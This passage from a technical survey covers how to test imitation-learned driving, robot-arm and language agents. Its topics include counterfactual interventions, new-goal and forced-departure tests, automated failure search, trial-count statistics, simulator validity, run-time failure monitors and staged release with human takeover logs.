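Some driving models describe their reasoning in words before they plan, so a test can check whether the plan depends on the object they name. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes that object, runs the model again and compares the two plans. It reports the change relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, because a shift of 20 centimeters means more for a model whose plan barely changes without camera input. A model that changes only its explanation does not pass. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise checks both the model's yes-or-no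 answer and its planned path, comparing the path with a reference path for the altered situation.

#### Paired routes

A closed-loop version of this test changes one feature of a whole drive. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same roads and traffic, but one contains something new. Some changes should make no difference, such as a traffic cone in the next lane. Others replace the reason for an action with an unfamiliar one, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. A third group requires behavior that is rare in the usual CARLA data, such as waiting at a blocked road.

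The success rate fell for all seven learned models. SimLingo fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, and PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of other road users, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. A rule-based driver that the researchers had extended to handle the new scenes fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that the changed routes were drivable.

In one set of scenes, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned models fell from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which also had a laser scanner that can detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

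Interventions find only the cues somebody thought to test. They also provide little information about drift, since an agent can respond correctly to every cue and still steer slightly to one side.

### New goals in the same scene

Changing the scene may never reveal that an agent always does what the scene suggests, regardless of its instructions. To test for this, the developer can keep the scene the same and change the instruction. The agent fails if it carries out the old task or heads where that task would have taken it.

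#### New destinations for recorded traffic

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) applied this idea to driving. A planner that only extends a car's past motion can do well on the recorded destinations, but it should fail when given new ones.

Causality9k is a set of about 9,096 driving scenarios built from 3,888 moving-car scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset, each of which begins with one second of recorded motion. A search program looked for other places the car could have gone by driving straight, turning or changing lanes. To exclude erratic routes, it discarded any that scored above 10 points, counting 1 point for each turn or straight stretch and 5 for each lane change. Each new destination was as far from the start as the original, and the program merged destinations that were very close together.

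The test runs in closed loop, with simulated drivers who react to the car. A run counts as complete if the car gets within two meters of its destination. Otherwise, it counts as a collision, a road departure, or, if neither happened, stuck.

Zhou, Shi and Li compared three planners:

- **Imitation alone.** MTR, a network trained on recorded traffic, predicts six possible paths. On the original destinations, the car followed the most probable one. On Causality9k, it followed the one that ended nearest the destination.
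- **Reinforcement learning alone.** The planner learned by trial and error from the map, the other road users, its own state and the destination.
- **Imitation with reinforcement learning.** A second network received MTR's internal features together with the car's position, speed and destination. It learned by trial and error to choose the acceleration and turning rate, with rewards for progress and arrival and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and jerky driving.

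The learning by trial and error used only the original destinations.

| Planner | Destinations | Completed | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 4.4% | 33.9% | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| Both | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation | Causality9k | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
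| Reinforcement learning | Causality9k | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | Causality9k | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised completion on Causality9k by 18.8 points, but collisions and road departures together rose from 24.5% to 49.1% of runs. The imitator mostly failed by getting stuck. With the combined planner, some of those runs reached the destination and others ended in accidents. Zhou, Shi and Li conclude that the combined planner is safer as well as more adaptable, but their results contradict the claim about safety. Increasing the penalties for collisions and road departures fivefold did not help much, because road departures fell to 23.9% but collisions rose to 27.3%.

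The results are weaker evidence of copying than the paper's title suggests, because MTR never receives the destination. A model that does not know the destination will fail this test whether or not it copies past motion. When MTR followed its most probable path, it completed 20.6% of runs on Causality9k, or about 1,870, compared with 51.0% of 3,888 runs on the original destinations, or about 1,980. Causality9k appears to include those original destinations, so they could account for nearly all of MTR's successes there. Choosing the path nearest the destination is a partial remedy, but Zhou, Shi and Li did not test that version on the original destinations, so we cannot measure how much the new destinations reduced its completion rate.

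A cleaner version of the benchmark would give every planner the destination as an input and report results for new destinations separately. It would also include a driver that can reach them, as Fail2Drive did with its rule-based driver, because a car already moving fast toward a junction may be unable to make the turn the new destination requires.

The rest of the system has to stay fixed during such a test because other components can also affect the result. In the same experiments, with realistic vehicle motion, the imitator completed 51.0% of the original runs when a separate controller smoothed its planned path, but only 9.3% without the controller.

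#### Two ways for a robot to reach for the wrong place

Earlier tests counted which object a robot picked up after a new instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues also ran their test on FastWAM and LingBot-VA, two models trained to predict future images. The models went for the original object in 98.3% and 96.3% of trials, respectively, so learning to predict images had not taught either one to follow a new request.

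In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two shortcuts by recording where the gripper first closes. When they asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene, three went to where the scene's usual target stood, so the scene alone determined their motion. Pi0 and Pi0-FAST went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scenes, and Pi0.5 did so in most runs. These models responded to the words by recalling a location. Counting picked-up objects can miss this difference if the old target stands where the new one used to be.

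Another test moved the requested object without changing the instruction. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location, while Pi0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues then blocked the direct connection from the instruction to Pi0.5's actions, so that words could affect the motion only through the image. By a stricter count, the number of runs that reached the moved object rose from 29 to 64. In the original scenes, the altered model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs, so testing only in those scenes would not have revealed the connection's effect.

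### Forced departures

None of the tests so far measures recovery directly. To do that, the developer puts the agent in a bad position and scores what happens from there. A single success rate mixes this ability with performance on the path:

overall success = (1 − q) × success on the path + q × success after a departure,

where *q* is the share of runs that leave the path. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of runs that stay on the path and 10% of those that leave it, and 20% of runs leave it. Its overall success is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. A second agent that succeeds in 79% of runs on the path and 74% off it also gets 78%.

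The two agents' scores differ once the share of runs that leave the path changes. If half the runs leave it, the first agent drops to 52.5% and the second only to 76.5%. In a laboratory where only 2% of runs leave it, the first scores 93.3% and looks much better than the second.

#### Cars and robot arms

For a car, the usual departure is a sideways shift or a turn away from the lane, as in Waymo's off-center starts. Testing several distances shows how far off course the agent can be and still recover. The developer should also confirm that the simulator produced the intended departure. When Goff and colleagues commanded a half-meter sideways shift in comma.ai's world model, the simulated car moved less than that. A delay can also push a car off course. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), NVIDIA's researchers added about 250 milliseconds of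 lag to the controls. They report that the car recovered well but give no rate for this test.

Testers can start a robot arm from the state left by a failed attempt. *EgoRecovery* (2026), for instance, starts with a disk resting beside its groove. The test arrangements differ from those in the recovery demonstrations, so a policy can't pass by replaying a demonstration.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 such situations by letting six models attempt LIBERO tasks and saving the simulator's state when something went wrong. The table shows the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from normal starts and from these saved states. The last column gives the results when its training also includes human demonstrations of recovery.

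| Suite | Normal start | After a failure | After a failure, with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Object | 98.4% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| LIBERO-100 | 94.5% | 19.3% | 23.6% |

Recovery depended heavily on what had gone wrong. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time when it only had to repeat a missed grasp, but 7.9% when it first had to clear away something that blocked the task. Policies also recovered less often as the action chunks they executed grew from 4 to 32 actions. Chunking can keep small errors from growing, but it delays the response to a dropped object.

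These rates probably understate how often a robot would recover in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of situations in which one of six models had failed, and some of those models are among the ones being tested. The benchmark is better suited to comparing policies than to estimating recovery rates.

Developers can also look for recoveries in ordinary runs. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) does this by checking, for each failed action, whether a later action achieved the same sub-goal. This requires no extra rollouts, but each agent faces only the departures it caused. A careful agent that fails only in difficult situations could look worse at recovering than a clumsy one that keeps dropping things within easy reach. Forcing the same departures on every agent avoids this problem.

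#### Language agents

For a language agent, the departure is a wrong action or a misleading result in the middle of a task. The test works as follows:

1. Run each task several times without interference, to see how often the agent normally reaches the right final state.
2. At a chosen step, replace one of the agent's actions with a plausible mistake, or corrupt one result that it receives.
3. Make sure that a solution still exists, then let the agent continue alone.
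4. Record separately whether it notices, whether it changes its plan, whether it repeats itself and whether it finishes the task.

The earlier experiments on running totals and household tasks used the agent's own mistakes, either by rewriting its history or by replaying a failed run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) corrupted the tools instead. Six models carried out 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials one tool call returned either an error message or a believable but false value.

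The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a false value, and 26.8% of trials with nothing wrong. Because of these false alarms, the 58.8% overstates how well the models detected false values. Telling them to check every result made no difference. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in as many as 22.2% of trials.

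The recovery rates would have been easy to misread without step 1. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as the model's own fault-free run, but two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Models with extra reasoning recovered about as well as their ordinary versions, so a single success rate would have hidden that they noticed fewer faults and changed their plans more often.

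If an agent fails to recover from a corrupted tool, the test doesn't show that imitation caused the failure. A full test should also include the agent's own errors, because an agent may distrust a strange tool result and still build on a wrong file edit that it made itself.

### Automated search for failures

People write tests for problems they can imagine, but a search program can try many more combinations and use each result to choose the next. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to find conditions in which a robot policy fails. This agent learns which kinds of change are likely to cause failures, so it can also rank untested conditions by risk. *RedVLA* (2026) applies red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behavior, to vision-language-action models in physical tasks.

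In driving, the search usually controls the other cars. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a typical loop. The program records one drive, picks a nearby car, gives it a physically possible path that would cause trouble, and runs the scene again. A generator turns the simulated traffic into realistic camera images, the driving model plans from these images, and the simulator carries out the plan.

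A search that only maximizes crashes will soon find scenes where a car swerves into the agent and leaves it no time to react. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits this by changing the behavior of only a few important road users and keeping the traffic close to what a model learned from data. *ScenePilot* (2026) also steers its search toward cases at the boundary of what a driving policy can handle. Even with these methods, a crash should count as a failure only if it happens again when the developer repeats the scene, and if a competent driver or a program with full information can avoid it.

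Developers can also train on the scenes that a search finds, within limits. *RiskStage* (2026) generated dangerous versions of recorded drives, kept 119 for testing and retrained three driving models on mixtures that included the other 549. In open loop, all three models had the fewest collisions on the dangerous test scenes when trained only on dangerous scenes. In closed loop, they drove best when dangerous scenes made up a quarter or half of the mixture, so a developer who looked only at the open-loop results would have used too many.

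A search can uncover failures from any of the mechanisms, but it doesn't show which one caused a given failure. If a car hits a van that cuts in, the developer still has to find out why by removing the van, changing the car's speed reading or starting the car from a different position. The share of generated scenes that end in a crash also doesn't measure how often the car would crash on real roads, because the program selected those scenes for being dangerous.

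### Matching tests to mechanisms

| Test | Mechanism it can detect | Result that counts as failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines that should fail | Benchmarks that reward copying, replay, inaction or ignoring an input | A crippled policy scores close to the best agents | Whether a particular agent uses the shortcut |
| Cue interventions | Copycat problem and causal confusion; hidden information, if the developer adds the missing input | The action follows an irrelevant cue or ignores a real cause, or success jumps when the agent receives the missing fact | Cues that nobody suspected, and slow drift |
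| New goals in the same scene | Memorized motions and neglected instructions | The agent pursues the old goal or goes to a remembered place | Errors on familiar goals, and poor recovery |
| Forced departures | Compounding error and missing recovery skills | Success after a departure is far below success on the path, although recovery is possible | Departures of a kind the developer did not try |
| Automated search | Any mechanism, including unexpected changes in the world | A repeatable failure that a competent agent could avoid | The cause of the failure and its frequency in use |

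## How much testing is enough, and what can only be caught in use?

A test aimed at the right weakness can still mislead if it has too few runs. Suppose a robot completes 50 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. For n trials,

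(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 6%, and 300 leave room for 1%. For a robot that packs 165 items an hour, as Ultra's did, 1% would still mean about three mistakes every two hours.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Comparing two good policies usually takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain and the gap between them may be small. Let the true rates be p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an engineer needs about

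n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each policy. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For success rates of 95% and 90%, the formula gives 432, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. It thus takes about 870 trials in all to show that one policy fails half as often as the other. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 356 trials of each.

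Robot laboratories usually run far fewer trials, between 10 and 60 according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). According to *RoboLab* (2026), when the success rate on a task is near 50%, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter practice at the Toyota Research Institute, where a team runs 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The scorers don't know which policy they are watching, and the policies run in random order. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". When success rates are near 50%, even 50 trials of each policy can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more.

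An average over many tasks varies less than a result for one task. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) repeatedly sampled six runs for each of 54 task variants from a pool of 2,700 runs. The average score was 34.6, and 95% of the samples fell between 30.7 and 38.5. An evaluation of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two agents three points apart.

### Fifty trials from five scenes

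These formulas assume that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the robot will face. Repeating a starting scene breaks this assumption. In a towel-folding comparison by Snyder and colleagues, each policy's 50 trials came from five starting arrangements, with ten trials each. If results from the same arrangement have a correlation of ρ, then *m* trials of each of *k* arrangements say as much about new arrangements as

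km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 trials are worth about nine. If the arrangement alone decides the result, ρ is 1 and they are worth five. More repeats would measure success on those five arrangements more precisely, but would add nothing about a sixth.

The unit to count therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory robots that do one job after another without a reset, so a misplaced part can spoil later jobs. It counts whole runs, because treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty.

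Even the corrected number helps only if the test scenes are a fair sample of the scenes that matter. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined the 50 standard starting scenes for each task in LIBERO's Object suite. In six of the ten tasks, the target object starts in the same place in every scene, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 centimeters. The researchers shifted the target by 4 to 12 centimeters and kept only the shifts at which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which showed that a robot could still do the task.

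| Model | Standard scenes | Shifted target |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

No number of extra trials on the standard scenes would have revealed this difference. The scores also depend on how many actions a model executes between observations. Both models executed ten in this comparison. With its default of 50, Pi0.5 scored 85.7% on the standard scenes and 40.2% on the shifted ones.

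Ide and colleagues also found that LIBERO-Plus, the perturbation benchmark, adds technical parameters to 85% of its instructions. Removing these parameters raised one model's success rate on the Object suite from 7.3% to 59.0%. Success rates for eight of the ten models changed by at most 8.2 percentage points on any suite, so the added text distorts mainly comparisons that include at least one of the other two models.

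### One network or a training method?

Training adds another source of chance, as the spread between Codevilla and colleagues' random seeds showed, so a claim about a training method needs several networks. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error for *k* seeds with n trials each is

√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)).

Suppose *s* is 5 points and the average success rate is 90%. Testing one network 1,000 times gives a standard error of 5.1 points, while testing five networks 200 times each gives 2.4 points.

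*In-Context VLA* (2026) follows this advice by retraining each of three methods from three seeds and reporting the spread. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) states that its confidence intervals apply only to the training seeds it observed. It tests on 1,000 newly sampled starting scenes in addition to the benchmark's fixed ones. Someone who plans to deploy one particular network has a different question to answer, and should run the trials on that network.

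### Tests that can stop early

Running 50 more trials after an inconclusive result and then repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false discovery above 5%, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start.

In STEP, the sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, the engineer first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable error rate. STEP spreads that error rate over the trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the test either ends with a winner or continues with another pair.

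In the towel-folding task, the two policies were saved early and late in the same training run. The early one succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the late one in 92%. STEP would have needed only 19 to 23 trials of each to distinguish them, depending on the maximum number allowed. The late policy's error on held-out demonstrations was only 16% lower, so the open-loop score showed little of the improvement. In another task, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP could not establish which was better. By the formula above, reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take nearly 500 trials of each policy.

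Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit, so that a robot that finishes 90% of a task scores higher than one that never moves. Their method works like a bet against the claim that the new policy is no better. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where r_new and r_old are the two scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, which the method sets before seeing them. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level. If the new policy always scored 1, the old one always scored 0.5, and ξ stayed at 0.5, the stake would grow by a quarter each time and pass 20 after 14 pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer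 trials than standard fixed-size tests.

### Comparisons across laboratories

A sequential test reduces the number of trials but doesn't make the scenes more varied. *RoboArena*, by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), addresses this by spreading the work over seven universities with the same type of robot arm. Evaluators set up any scene and task they like. A server assigns them two unnamed policies, which they run from closely matched starting positions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which they preferred and explain why.

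RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this full ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did, and it was already close after about 100 comparisons. The check favored RoboArena somewhat, because its comparisons and the full ranking came from the same scenes, while the conventional evaluation used different ones.

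RoboArena is more useful for ranking policies than for deciding whether one is safe to deploy. Gao and colleagues point out that evaluators' preferences do not give a policy's probability of success on a fixed task. Evaluators also change many things at once, so their results cannot isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle.

Automation can reduce the human labor needed for fixed-task trials. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, in which learned programs judge success and reset the scene. One robot station ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. Its results closely matched those of human-run tests. However, errors in the success judge bias the measured success rate, and the reset program determines which scenes the robot starts from.

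### Can a simulator replace the robot?

Even 850 trials a day is slow compared with simulation. A physics simulator can rank policies well if its images and controls match the real robot closely. Gao and colleagues report results from SIMPLER, a simulator built for this purpose, on six versions of a Google robot policy. Success in simulation correlated with real success at an average of 0.92 across three kinds of task. Error in predicting recorded actions correlated with real success at only 0.31.

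A world model, like the one comma.ai uses to train its driving policy, is an alternative that doesn't require anyone to build each object by hand. The world model predicts images, and the policy chooses its next actions from them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a version of the video generator Veo 2 trained further on robot data. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on a two-armed robot.

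In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. A high correlation does not rule this out, because the correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly half the real rate.

The team also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar scenes, then rebuilt those scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new target object the most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success, but with so few kinds of change, a correlation this high could arise by chance. Its comparisons between five policies also matched real results well for new backgrounds and extra objects. With new target objects, all the policies did poorly, so there was little difference to predict.

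The videos also showed why the policy failed. When asked to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it reached for a familiar banana instead. In other generated scenes, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, or touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team reproduced these unsafe behaviors with real props. Testers can therefore use a world model to find some dangers that would be risky to look for on a real robot. But each run lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper made contact.

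Other world models have erred in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. Its training method reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *PrimeSim* (2026), however, a comparison model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, while PrimeSim stayed within 7 points for all eight policies. *DreamTrue* and *PrimeSim* measured these errors against a physics simulator, so they do not show how well the predictions match reality.

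Rankings can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated images with fewer computing steps. By contrast, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 with real success for six RoboArena policies. That test was easier because the world model was given the actions each policy had taken in the real trial and only had to predict their effects. The test didn't check whether the policies would choose the same actions when they saw generated images.

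So rankings usually carry over to real-world tests for the kinds of policy and task that researchers have checked, but absolute success rates do not. The evidence for unfamiliar situations is encouraging but limited. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that nobody has validated these substitutes for real-world testing on manipulating an object within the hand, where contact is especially hard to simulate.

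A simulator with a known bias can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. The basic idea is to run some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, then adjust the simulated success rate by the average difference. If a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and its success rate in 50 paired scenes is 12 points higher on the real robot than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 82%. The precision of this estimate depends mostly on the 50 pairs, so the simulator helps only if the policy tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes in simulation as on the real robot.

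### Alarms while the robot is working

Some situations are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in a test of practical size. One that arises once in 5,000 tasks has only a 6% chance of appearing in 300 trials. A run-time monitor checks the robot as it works and raises an alarm at signs of trouble, which can include unfamiliar inputs, inconsistent plans or stalled progress.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

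Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, developed a monitor called FIDeL that needs only a few dozen successful demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. It divides each camera image into patches and measures how far they are from the patches at the most similar moment in the demonstrations.
2. It compares this distance with a threshold set from demonstrations it has not used for the first step.
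3. If the distance is too large, a vision-language model compares the current image with a normal one and decides whether the difference threatens the task.

The last step matters because many unfamiliar things are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. The complete system detected 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of the other observations, so it raised a false alarm on about one in four of those. If 1% of observations showed a failure, only about 3% of alarms would be correct. FIDeL may also miss errors of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because each image can look normal by itself.

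We can judge FIDeL's distance score on its own, before the threshold and the vision-language model are applied, by how often it is higher for an abnormal image than for a normal one. Random guessing would give 50%. The rate was 86.7% for a robot that had learned soldering by imitation, and 70.5% for a more varied set of ten tasks performed by people controlling a robot arm.

#### Inconsistent plans and stalled progress

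The dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks how a policy behaves rather than how familiar the situation is. A policy that plans in action chunks predicts some of the same future steps more than once. If it plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right, something is probably wrong. Sentinel measures how much these overlapping predictions disagree and adds up the disagreement over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

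This check can miss a memorized motion, because a robot that confidently reaches for the wrong place still has consistent plans. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed this way, the first check alone caught 44% of failures, while the two together caught 93%. Adding the second check raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

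On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39% (95% bounds). Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which may be fast enough for a stalled robot but not for one about to drop a glass.

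Agia's experiments also show why unfamiliarity is a poor sign of failure. When the researchers changed the size of a box that a simulated robot had to close, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors based on image similarity raised a false alarm in all of those successful runs. The consistency check raised one in only 7% of them.

However, that check did little better than chance on the soldering robot, scoring 53.6% on the measure above. A monitor therefore needs to be tested on the robot and task it will watch, including on unusual but harmless scenes and failures that look normal.

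### Staged release and the takeover log

Because neither tests nor monitors catch everything, developers can release an agent in stages. A person first watches every run, then supervises several agents or responds to alarms. Developers give the agent more tasks and locations only if the results justify it. RoboArena does this on a small scale. Before other laboratories receive a new policy, a specially trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to stop it. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with shared human control, so a person can step in when a robot needs help.

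The 3/n rule can help set the size of each stage. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, so releasing the agent for 10,000 tasks could lead to 100 failures. If each failure would be serious, the next stage should be smaller or have a person supervising closely. Showing that fewer than one task in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which is usually practical only in supervised use.

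A log of human takeovers can measure several things during these stages:

- how often people step in, per task, hour or kilometer;
- which situations lead to takeovers, and how long people take to respond;
- how many takeovers had no alarm beforehand, which indicates how often the monitor misses a problem;
- how many alarms people dismissed, which indicates how often it is wrong.

The log should include the total number of tasks or hours, including those without incident. Gao and colleagues also recommend reporting resets and successes with human help separately, since counting an assisted task as a success overstates the agent's ability. Each entry should identify the software version.

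Takeovers are an imperfect measure of failure, because a cautious operator may step in when the agent would have recovered, and an inattentive one may miss a real mistake. A falling takeover rate can mean that the agent has improved, that people trust it more, or that it has received easier work. Reviewing a random sample of runs without takeovers helps find missed failures. Running the agent in a simulator from the moment before a takeover can suggest what it would have done, within the simulator's limits.

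Takeovers also provide training data from situations the agent reached itself, much as DAgger does. But retraining produces a new policy, and the old policy's clean runs don't establish the new one's failure rate. When Ide and colleagues trained Pi0.5 further on one task, its success rate stayed at 100% on the standard scenes but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the object was moved. A developer who updates an agent in use should repeat the tests on shifted scenes and return to closer supervision until the new version has its own record.
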